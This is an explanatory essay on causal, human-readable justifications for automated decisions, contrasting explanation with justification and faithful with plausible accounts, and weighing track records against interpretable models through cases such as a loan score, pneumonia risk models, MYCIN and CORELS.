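# Causal, human-readable justifications for AI decisions

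## What would a causal, readable justification of an AI decision look like?

Banks, courts and hospitals use computer systems to help decide whom to lend to, whom to detain and how to treat patients. Most of these systems are built by machine learning, in which a program goes through records of past cases and adjusts a set of numbers until its outputs fit what happened. The result can be anything from a short sum that fits on a card to a network of billions of numbers that nobody can read. Either way, the people affected may ask for reasons, which researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to supply. To be useful, the reasons must be readable, meaning an ordinary person can follow them, and causal, meaning they name what actually produced the decision. Someone who has lost something because of the decision will usually also want grounds for thinking it was right.

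Take an invented lender with a very simple system. It computes

score = income ÷ 5 − debt ÷ 5 + years in current job

with income and debt in thousands, and it approves anyone who reaches 6. An applicant has an income of 30,000, debts of 15,000 and one year in her job. Her score is 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, so the lender turns her down. "Why was I refused?" she asks. The lender could give her any of these answers:

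- The system is rarely wrong.
- The rule gives you 4, and we require 6.
- With less debt you would have got the loan.
- Debt of this size really does lead to default, and that is a fair ground for refusal.

All of them can be true at once. She learns from the track record that this lender's refusals are usually sound, but not which of her three facts counted or whether her refusal is one of the rare mistakes. The rule lets her check the arithmetic and perhaps discover that a clerk typed in 15,000 when she owes 5,000. It does not help her understand why anyone should divide debt by five or why the threshold is 6.

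The remark about less debt gives her something she can act on. Debts of 5,000 would have brought her score to exactly 6. An income of 40,000 or three years in the job would have done the same, so "because of your debt" is one of several true answers. She still doesn't know whether paying off 10,000 would make her a safer borrower or only raise her score. Only the claim that debt leads to default defends the refusal on its merits, and that claim could be true even if the system had never looked at her debts.

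### Explaining and justifying

An explanation is an account of why a decision came out as it did, while a justification is an account of why it is right or acceptable. A justification may or may not describe how the decision-maker reached the decision. The arithmetic and the remark about less debt are explanations. The claim that debt leads to default and is a fair ground for the decision is a justification, and the track record is also a justification of a kind.

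*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, also using a loan refusal. A lender who tells an applicant that her income falls below the threshold has explained the refusal. She may still ask what makes the threshold legitimate, and the lender then has to cite its credit policy, the statistics behind the threshold and the regulator's guidelines. The paper also gives an example of how this can go wrong. A company's software rejects job applicants from outside one affluent neighbourhood, and the company tells them that it hires nearby to support the local economy. That reason is acceptable, but it may also be a cover for keeping out poorer or more ethnically diverse candidates.

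*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) builds on an older version of this distinction from the philosophy of action. Motivating reasons move someone to act, while normative reasons count in favour of the act. In the paper's example, John gives blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease, knows the transfusion service will test for it, and can't be bothered to see his doctor. This explains why he went to the donation van but doesn't justify going, since he puts other people at risk. Babic and colleagues conclude that what matters to people subject to automated decisions is a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation. They compare this to an appeals court, which reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion without trying to find out what really moved the judge.

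The comparison seems to prove less than they want. They concede that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appeals court, and the neighbourhood filter is a similar case, since the stated reason is respectable but a different one drove the decision. Nobody can find such cases without asking what produced the decision. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, call for both explanation and justification. They argue that the people affected want to know how an outcome came about and why it is right, and that XAI has so far mostly explained how.

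### Following a system, and trusting an account of it

A system is interpretable when a person can follow how it gets from information about a case, such as income, to a decision. The invented score is interpretable. A system is statistically defensible when its measured error rates on suitable data support using it, whether or not anyone can follow it. A system can have either property without the other. Babic and colleagues point to paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. They also imagine a simple, transparent system for allocating donor organs that weighs all the right factors properly, but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone can understand that rule, and understanding it will make them trust the system less.

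An explanation is faithful when it correctly states which factors produced the decision and how. It is plausible when people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the lender's letter attributes the decision to the applicant's missed payments. This is plausible, because a lender would care about missed payments, but it is unfaithful, because the score takes no account of payment history. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a more serious case in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that misrepresents how the model reached it. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination of all, since the judge will rely on it.

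People can't detect unfaithfulness by reading an explanation carefully, either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that someone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) recounts that researchers have often measured plausibility instead, for instance by checking how closely the words a model highlights match those that human annotators marked. Checking the invented score takes one line of arithmetic, but for large models researchers use indirect tests, whose results can differ from task to task and model to model. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls this an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg would ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. That is sensible, but the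 judge would still need to know how much faithfulness is enough.

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate step after the decision. If the lender replaces its sum with a neural network, a widely used program called LIME can make many small changes to the applicant's file, record the network's output for each, and fit a simple weighted sum to the results. The lender then reports the weights as the reasons. Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalisation and object that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but not follow it everywhere, so the weights that fit one refused applicant will not fit the next.

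A post hoc explanation can still be faithful, and a system is not necessarily interpretable because its makers describe it that way. Jacovi and Goldberg mention attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language model draws on each word of a text. Some researchers treated these weights as built-in explanations until tests cast doubt on that view.

The literature uses "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) finds that some authors distinguish the two and others use them interchangeably. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), practitioners tended to treat explainability as the broader term, and most wanted common definitions. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), written for the American standards agency NIST, ties interpretation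 to the user. In its example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic. The confusion extends beyond these two words. When the position paper *Position* (2026) surveyed researchers, 34 responses named six classes of explanation and 40 distinct methods. In what follows, "interpretable" describes systems, "explanation" describes accounts of decisions, and "explainability" has no separate meaning.

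### Two causal questions

"Debt was the cause" can mean that debt caused the system's output, or that debt causes default, the outcome the system predicts. In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) trace these two meanings to separate research traditions and warn that a predictive model picks up correlations in its training data, which may not match the causes at work in the world.

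Payday loans show how much the answers can differ. These are American loans of $100 to $500, typically due on the borrower's next payday. In *Information Asymmetries in Consumer Credit Markets*, Dobbie and Skiba (2013) studied the records of three large lenders. In one of their two samples, each extra $50 borrowed was associated with an increase of 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points in the chance of default. A system trained on such records could well learn to count a larger loan against an applicant, and an explanation that reported this would be faithful to how the system decides.

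Dobbie and Skiba found that a $50 larger loan *lowered* the chance of default by 22 to 33 percent. The lenders in that sample offered loans in $50 steps, up to half of a borrower's two-weekly pay, so they could compare people with almost the same pay who got different offers. A second method, applied to other stores, gave 17 to 23 percent. Larger loans had more defaults in the raw figures because riskier people choose larger loans. A lender who concluded from its model that larger loans cause defaults, and made smaller loans to protect borrowers, would probably get more defaults.

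None of this shows whether the invented applicant's 15,000 of debt raises the risk of default. Dobbie and Skiba cite a study of car loans in which borrowing $1,000 more raised a given borrower's chance of default by 16 percent. Ganong and Noel (2020), in *Liquidity versus Wealth in Household Debt Obligations*, found that cutting what people owed on their mortgages without changing their short-term payments had no effect on default. So the effect seems to depend on the kind of debt, and it can't be learned from the scoring rule. People may be tempted to infer it from the rule anyway because the rule is simple. *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"* (2021) observes that people can misread causes into any predictive model, simple or complex. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) documents this mistake in business research, where claims about what raises a *predicted* outcome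 become claims about what raises the outcome itself.

A justification can also cite a real cause that the model doesn't use. Suppose heavy debt does cause default, but the lender's system ignores debt and decides by postcode. Then "debt leads to default" is true but doesn't explain why the applicant was refused a loan. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give a mild example in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. One common method of dividing credit among inputs misdescribed the model by giving body mass index some of the credit. It did so because body mass index is correlated with the inputs the model did use.

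The same method did better for other purposes. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the method identified more of those 40 than a rival that credits only the inputs a model uses. They conclude that a refused borrower needs an explanation that is true to the model, while a biologist needs one that is true to the data.

That is only half right for the borrower, who needs to know what the system did if she wants to contest the refusal, but what makes people repay if she wants to become a better risk. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) illustrates the difference with a hospital that screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms, where cough drops may change the prediction but will not change the infection. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026)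 gives the lending example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. Similarly, the invented applicant could borrow 10,000 from a cousin, off the books, and clear most of her recorded debt. She would then score 6 but be no more likely to repay. Avasarala and colleagues point out that once enough people do this, the lender's predictions get worse, it retrains its model, and the advice stops working.

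A lender can predict defaults without knowing what causes them. If people with debts like hers default more often, for whatever reason, refusing them saves money. But the lender then has to remove "leads to" from its justification and argue instead that it is fair to refuse a person for resembling people who default. That may be fair, but better evidence about debt would not settle the question.

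### What "matching human judgement" can mean

People often want a system's reasons to match human judgement. They can mean that the reasons should use concepts people have, take the form of reasons people give, or let people judge the decision correctly.

The invented score does well on concepts because everyone knows what income, debt and years in a job are. A network reading bank transactions might respond to a pattern that nobody has a word for. Familiar concepts don't guarantee much, though, since a red sports car is also a familiar concept.

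The score does badly on form because people seldom give their reasons as weighted sums. Zerilli notes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that they overwhelmingly explain actions by beliefs and desires, for example that the loan officer didn't want to lose money and thought the applicant couldn't repay. Kolářová and Schmude argue that people expect the same of software because they see in it the purposes of the institution behind it. A language model could easily meet this expectation by turning 6 − 3 + 1 = 4 into a polite paragraph about the lender's concern for the applicant's monthly budget, but no such concern was part of the calculation.

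Biran and McKeown's *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* tested whether generated justifications in ordinary language help people without technical training decide if a prediction is accurate, and found that they helped significantly. This benefit is not evidence that the justifications were faithful to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text as the grounds for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the highlighted words and distrust the highlighted punctuation, so they make better decisions, even though every highlight is false as an account of what the model did.

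How much that matters depends on who is judging. A loan officer who only has to decide when to overrule the system could work quite well with such a signal, but it isn't enough for the applicant whose debts a clerk mistyped, because she needs to see the 15,000 figure.

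## Is a good track record enough to justify a decision?

The lender could tell the applicant it refused that its system is rarely wrong. The lender needs figures to show that the system is statistically defensible. American credit law has a "statistically sound" standard for scoring systems.

### What the figures measure

The lender needs past cases with known outcomes that it did not use to set its rule, which researchers call held-out data. A flexible enough rule can fit the cases used to set it by matching their quirks, so only success on other cases is evidence that it predicts well. Suppose the lender has 10,000 held-out cases, all people it lent to before it had a score, so it knows who repaid. It runs the score on each case and finds that 400 of the answers would have been wrong, an error rate of 4 percent.

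A different 10,000 borrowers would have given a slightly different rate. The usual formula for the margin is

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4 percentage points, so the lender can report a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.4 percent. If it repeated the whole test many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. This holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the people on whom the lender will use the score.

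When a system gives a probability instead of a yes or no, the lender can also check its calibration. A system is calibrated if about a fifth of the cases it scores at 0.2 turn out positive, and likewise for other scores. Calibration alone is a weak test. If a tenth of all borrowers default, a system that gives everybody 0.1 is perfectly calibrated even though it doesn't distinguish between borrowers.

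The 4 percent is the error rate when the lender applies its rule to many people, not the chance that this applicant's refusal is a mistake. Suppose the score would have refused 1,000 of the 10,000 borrowers, and 300 of those 1,000 repaid. The other 100 errors are borrowers it would have approved who then defaulted. So 30 percent of the refusals are mistakes, compared with about 1 percent of the approvals, and this applicant was refused. Approving all 10,000 would have produced 800 errors, so the score halves the number of errors, but it also turns away 300 people who would have repaid.

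Hospitals have the same problem with a single accuracy figure. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*, pointed out that the most accurate model may not have the balance of errors a hospital wants. Sending a dangerously ill patient home is much worse than admitting someone who would have recovered at home.

### The case for relying on a track record

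The alternative to a formula is usually a person, and people are often worse at prediction, so an applicant who insists on a loan officer who gives reasons may get worse decisions. The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. By 1996 Meehl and William Grove had collected 136 studies. The formula did clearly better in 64, about equally well in 64, and worse in 8.

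London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, discusses an older demand that an expert system justify its advice by the causal knowledge and principles of its field. But medicine often lacks such knowledge. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for some seventy years before John Vane worked out how it relieves pain. London argues that where nobody understands the causes, it is wrong to prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one, because the less accurate system leads to more missed diagnoses and needless tests.

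Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend the same conclusion using reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. People were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. Similarly, a doctor can be justified in trusting the chemotherapy dose that a reliable system recommends.

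"Reliable" here covers how people designed and maintain the system and whether its outputs make sense to experts, as well as its test scores. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of a system that rates criminality from photographs of faces. It might test well and still fail this standard, because experts have no reason to think that face shape indicates criminality. This concedes quite a lot, because experts can reject a system that tests well on these grounds only if somebody knows what the system is responding to.

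Babic and colleagues also think people can trust a system they don't understand, but they ask for more than reliability. Someone must be able to give an ethically acceptable justification for how the system's use distributes benefits and harms. If it allocates donor organs, they must show that it distributes them fairly. For a system that predicts when patients will die, they must decide whether to tell patients at all. Describing the system's inner workings wouldn't settle either question. Babic and colleagues add that people trust medicines because of clinical trials and the agencies that oversee them, and that nobody would trust a drug agency they thought had no interest in safety. That is plausible, but a clinical trial tests much more than an evaluation on held-out records does.

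### Evidence about a group, decisions about a person

Courts often reject the kind of argument the lender is making. In a standard example, a bus hits someone at night and nobody sees its colour, but the Blue Bus Company operates 80 percent of the buses in town. Few people would make the company pay on that evidence alone, though many would accept the word of a witness who says the bus was blue and is right 80 percent of the time.

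The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen proposed another case. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organiser picks one at random and sues him for the price of a ticket. It is 50.1 percent likely that he didn't pay, and a civil court requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. If that probability were enough, the organiser could win against all 1,000 people, including the 499 who paid. Legal scholars call such figures naked statistical evidence.

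Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that the statistical evidence lacks a causal link to the fact. The witness says "blue" because the bus was blue, and would probably have said something else about a red one. The company's share of the traffic would have been the same whichever bus was involved. This difference remains even if, as a defender of statistics can argue, we believe the witness only because such witnesses are usually right, which is also a statistic.

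The applicant's file is less purely statistical than the bus company's market share, because the debts are her own and may help to cause a default. But a lender can't have evidence that was caused by the event, as the witness's testimony was, because the default hasn't happened yet. Requiring such evidence would rule out prediction altogether. This seems a fair reply for lenders and for doctors choosing a treatment, since neither accuses anybody. It is harder to accept when a court detains a defendant because people like him tend to reoffend.

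"People like him" is also ambiguous, because the refused applicant belongs to many groups at once. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose that 30 percent of all refusals are mistakes, but the rate is 45 percent among refused people with less than two years in their job. The lender could also look only at the 25 refused people whose files most resemble the applicant's. If 8 of them repaid, the rate is 32 percent, with a confidence interval of about 15 to 54 percent. Narrowing the group can make its members more like the applicant, but it leaves too few people for a precise estimate. To choose a group sensibly, the lender needs a view on which facts matter to repayment, and can't get that from the error rates alone.

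### High scores without the right rules

The choice of test cases can also hide what a system has failed to learn. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, at Groningen and Utrecht, generated cases from rules they already knew, so that they could check which rules a network had picked up. They repeated an experiment that Trevor Bench-Capon had published in 1993, about an invented benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

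- be at least 60 (women) or 65 (men);
- have paid four of the last five contributions;
- be the patient's spouse;
- not be absent from the UK;
- have no more than £3,000 in capital;
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Each file held 12 facts that mattered and 52 that didn't. The researchers trained small neural networks on 2,400 files, half of them eligible, and tested them on new files of the same kind. The networks got about 99 percent right. The researchers then made test files in which the claimant met every condition except possibly one. The networks scored between 50 and 53 percent when only age and sex decided the case, and 50 percent when only distance and type of patient did. In the age test, 57.5 percent of the claimants were too young, so a program that refused everyone would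 have scored higher than the networks.

They could score 99 percent on the ordinary test because most ineligible claimants failed on several conditions at once, 4.1 on average in Bench-Capon's data. Somebody who checked only four of the six conditions would have classified 98.95 percent of those cases correctly. Steging and colleagues also made "near-miss" files, in which every ineligible claimant failed on exactly one condition, and used them for both training and testing. For the networks with one hidden layer, the percentages of correct answers were:

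| Training files | Ordinary test | Near-miss test | Age rule only | Distance rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,400 near-miss | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 near-miss | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

If a welfare office chose between the two networks trained on 2,400 files by their scores on the ordinary test, it would pick the wrong one. That network scores higher, 99.0 percent to 96.1, but it learned almost nothing about two of the six rules. The table also shows what can happen when a population changes. If obviously ineligible people stopped applying, the office would be left with near misses, and the same unchanged network's score would drop from 99 percent to 72.

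The researchers found a similar gap with a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must repair damage they have caused. These rules depend on ten yes-or-no facts, so there are 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples got 98 to 99 percent right in an ordinary test. But those with three hidden layers wrongly predicted a duty to pay in 87.5 percent of cases where the only obstacle to liability was that the act could not be imputed to the person.

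These networks were tiny by present standards. Larger ones might well learn all the rules, but the ordinary test would not show whether they had. The special tests did reveal this, and they also pointed to better training data. But writing such tests requires knowing the right rules first, and a lender has no list of the true conditions for repaying a loan. Standard explanation programs are only a partial substitute. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) found that LIME and a similar program called SHAP showed which inputs mattered but did not fully expose unsound reasoning about them.

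### Safe in hospital, unsafe at home

In the 1990s, American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11 percent of whom had died. The researchers built eight models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. For each model, they counted the deaths among patients it predicted would survive, rather than treating all errors alike.

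Seven of the eight models could pick out the safest tenth of the test patients, about 435 people, and at most two people in each model's group had died. The eighth model couldn't single out so small a group. Two deaths in 435 is under half a percent, and the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is only about 1.7 percent.

But all these patients had been in hospital. To use the models to decide whom to treat at home, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption and warned that high accuracy was probably necessary but not sufficient for a useful system.

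The assumption failed for people with asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one method in the project, which generated readable rules, produced one saying that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The held-out patients had received the same care, so the rule also held when it was tested on them.

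Some invented numbers show the danger:

| Patients | Died, given the care they got | Would die if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 25% |
| Without asthma | 11% | 14% |

A model learns the middle column, but the doctor deciding whom to send home needs the last one. Researchers on causation write the difference like this:

P(death | asthma) = 0.05

P(death | asthma, do(home)) = 0.25

The "do" marks an intervention, meaning that someone sets one factor, here the place of treatment, and leaves the rest of the mechanism alone. Sending 1,000 asthmatics home would raise deaths among them from 50 to 250, while sending home 1,000 patients without asthma would raise deaths from 110 to 140. Yet the middle column makes asthmatics look like the best people to send home.

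More held-out data of the same kind would only have reinforced the mistake. Removing the asthma rule would make the model safer but would probably lower its score slightly on the held-out patients, because the rule correctly predicts what happened to them.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset, Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the networks, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who lived. The researchers still decided against trying the networks on patients. They knew ways to repair the asthma problem in a network, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially aggressive care, which could have led the network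 to treat pregnancy as protective. The logistic regression model had the same asthma problem, but the researchers could find the weight responsible and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of readable model that draws a separate graph for each input's effect. It showed the asthma effect again, along with two patterns the original project had missed: lower risk for people with chronic lung disease and for people with a history of chest pain. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so on these data they gave up no accuracy for readability. Caruana and colleagues only suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains the two new patterns, and they warn against reading causes into their graphs, which describe correlations. Someone who knows medicine still has to look at a graph and find it odd. Even the claim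 that asthmatics would do much worse at home comes from medical knowledge, because the data included nobody treated at home.

In a later talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model that was trained on a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95. He said it would still be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. The asthma case makes that hard to dispute for a model that has been tested only on held-out data.

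### Testing the decisions instead of the predictions

A defender of track records can accept all of this and say that the pneumonia researchers tested the wrong thing. They measured deaths under the usual care when they needed to know about deaths under a new policy. In a proper trial of a drug like aspirin, researchers decide at random who gets the drug, so they learn what happens when doctors give it, even if they have no idea why it works. The case for using an AI system without an explanation would be much stronger if it had been tested this way than if it had only scored well on old records.

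Cooper and colleagues ruled out sending patients home at random because some of the severely ill would have died. They suggested giving the system to randomly chosen doctors, then comparing their patients with other doctors' patients on how they fared and how many stayed at home. Such a trial might well have exposed the asthma rule, but only after some asthmatics had come to harm. A mistake about a smaller group, such as pregnant women, could easily be hidden by the average.

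A trial of this kind would also measure what people do with a system's advice, which Buijsman thinks the defenders of accuracy forget. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. In one experiment he cites, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a system that was right 86 percent of the time got 53.9 percent right. People without help did slightly better, at 55.5 percent, because those with help mostly stuck to their own first answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters did worse with an 85 percent accurate system than with a 75 percent accurate one, apparently because they stopped paying attention. So a system's error rate may be a poor guide to the error rate of the decisions people make with it.

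Buijsman concludes that outcomes themselves give us a reason to want explanations, but his evidence supports this less well. He admits that in experiments the usual kinds of explanation have done little to improve people's decisions. He blames the explanations, which also did not help people understand the systems, and he may be right. But his examples mainly show that we should test a system together with its users, which is another way of compiling a track record. He also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results, even with all its users' failings counted, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

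His argument about correcting mistakes seems stronger. A person may agree with every fact in her file and still think the conclusion doesn't follow. To say where the reasoning goes wrong, she needs to know how the decision-maker reached the conclusion, and she can't learn that from error rates.

Buijsman would therefore avoid using opaque systems to make decisions that people will want to dispute. He describes a health insurer whose system scores incoming claims. The insurer pays those with high scores automatically and checks a sample of them to make sure that the system stays accurate. All other claims go to an employee, who decides without the system's help and pays many of them. The employee presumably knows that the system didn't pass the claim, and may take that as a hint. But nobody is refused because of a score alone, and anyone who is refused can ask the employee why. The insurer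 relies on the system's track record only where a mistake costs the insurer money.

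## Can a decision system be written as if-then rules?

A system made of if-then rules can show anyone who disputes a decision which rules it used. MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s, did this for doctors. It worked out which bacteria were probably causing a severe infection and recommended antibiotics, using rules its builders had obtained from medical experts. For example, if an organism was round and a staining test showed it was "gram-negative", MYCIN concluded with a strength of 0.8 that it was *Neisseria*.

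In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how a doctor could type WHY whenever MYCIN asked for a fact about the patient. In their sample session, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and typing WHY displays the rule it is trying to apply. MYCIN has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection also began outside the hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY displays the next goal, which is to use the family to identify the organism. HOW traces a conclusion back to the rule that produced it or to something the doctor typed earlier.

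MYCIN recorded each goal, the rules it tried and whether they succeeded. To explain a decision, it looked up this record and translated the rules into English. These explanations were faithful because the rules it showed were the ones it had run.

### Rules without their reasons

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, tried to use its rules to teach medical students and found that the program could not justify them. His example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 paper, is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Tetracycline is an antibiotic that builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN's rules mentioned neither bones nor teeth. A doctor who asked why the program had ruled out tetracycline could get the rule, which explains the decision, but not the facts that justify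 the rule.

Knowing the reason for a rule matters most in unusual cases. A doctor who knows that the harm from tetracycline is blackened teeth can decide to risk it to save a child's life. She can't tell from the rule alone whether the drug would stain the child's teeth or kill him.

MYCIN's rules also didn't show whether there was a reason for the order of its questions. The program tried rules in numerical order, which depended on when they had been entered, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids for no medical reason. The order within a rule sometimes did have a reason. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before asking about alcoholism because its author assumed that children are not alcoholics, but that assumption wasn't written in the program.

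Adding the missing reasons is hard because each reason has further reasons behind it. Clancey notes that a full account of the tetracycline rule soon has to include the theory of chemical bonds, although most people are satisfied once they learn that the drug stains children's teeth. Doctors often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) had given up the idea that a justification is an objective record of why a rule is true. He now thought it should record what was wrong with the previous version of the rule, given how people had used it. That is good advice for maintaining a program, but some reasons for a rule, such as the staining, are true regardless of how people use the program.

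### Learning rules from data

MYCIN's developers could at least go back to the doctor who had suggested a rule, but when a program learns its rules from past cases, there is no such person to ask. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone et al., 2017) presents one such program, CORELS. It produces a rule list, which a person reads from the top until a rule fits the case. That rule gives the prediction, and a final "otherwise" covers cases that fit none of the rules.

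CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ (lambda) is a penalty that the user chooses. With λ = 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the errors by more than half a percentage point.

Trying every list would take too long. In one application the program had about 122 conditions to choose from, which gives 1.8 million possible lists of three rules and 25 billion of five. CORELS avoids this by building lists from the top down. Once a rule has decided a case, no later rule can change the answer, so every list that begins with the same rules will repeat the mistakes those rules make. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.35, and a partial list of four rules has already misclassified 34 percent of all cases. Any list that starts with those four rules must score at least 0.34 + 4 × 0.005 =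 0.36, so CORELS can discard them all without evaluating them. When it has examined or discarded every possible list, the best one it has found is certain to be the best possible.

That proof holds only for the training data, the conditions the researchers supplied and the penalty they chose. A different kind of model might do better, and the winning list might do worse on new people.

Angelino and colleagues tried CORELS on records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had been given a score by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The task was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years, as 46 percent of them did. CORELS produced this list:

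- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict none.

The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, using lists learned from the other nine. On average, the lists were right 66.5 percent of the time. COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about a person, was right 66.0 percent of the time when the researchers counted its medium and high scores as predictions of a new charge. Neither figure is impressive, because predicting "none" for everybody would have been right 54 percent of the time.

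The rule lists and COMPAS also both wrongly predicted a new charge more often for black people than for white people. Anyone reading the rule list can see how this could happen without race as an input. Black people in these records were younger and had more earlier crimes, 4.4 on average against 2.6 for white people, and the list uses only age, sex and earlier offences. People can then argue about whether a court should use those facts.

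However, they can't settle that argument by reading the list. A 19-year-old man learns exactly why the system flagged him, but his age and sex are hardly reasons to detain him. Angelino and colleagues themselves warn that CORELS's models are not causal and that nobody should use them to make policy. Clancey complained that MYCIN's rules omitted their reasons, but CORELS's rules may have no reason behind them beyond a pattern in the records.

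### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop CORELS, thinks such results should change which models courts, hospitals and lenders use. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that they should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. She argues that this second model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, the original would be unnecessary. If it matches 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong.

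This is a good argument against explanations that copy the model, but some explanations don't. For example, "With debts of 5,000 you would have got the loan" can be exactly true of an opaque model, and anyone with access to the model can check it by changing one number.

Rudin also argues that requiring an interpretable model often loses no accuracy, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or income. In a 2018 competition to predict credit default, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation attached, yet interpretable models did just as well as the black boxes. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained far more by reading their models to find and correct errors in the data.

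Rudin offers a general reason to expect this, which she calls the Rashomon set argument. A Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy on a dataset is within a small margin of the best. Because any dataset is finite, we usually can't determine from it which of many different models is right. If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it will probably include a simple one. Rudin presents this as a reason to look for a simple model, not as proof that one exists.

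If many models fit the data equally well but make different predictions about a person, even a perfectly faithful explanation of one model's prediction leaves out why the court is using that model. In a small example from the Florida data, seven of the ten lists were essentially the one above, but the other three had an extra rule that flagged people aged 23 to 25 with two or three earlier offences. So whether the system flagged a 24-year-old with two earlier offences depended on which tenth of the records the researchers had set aside.

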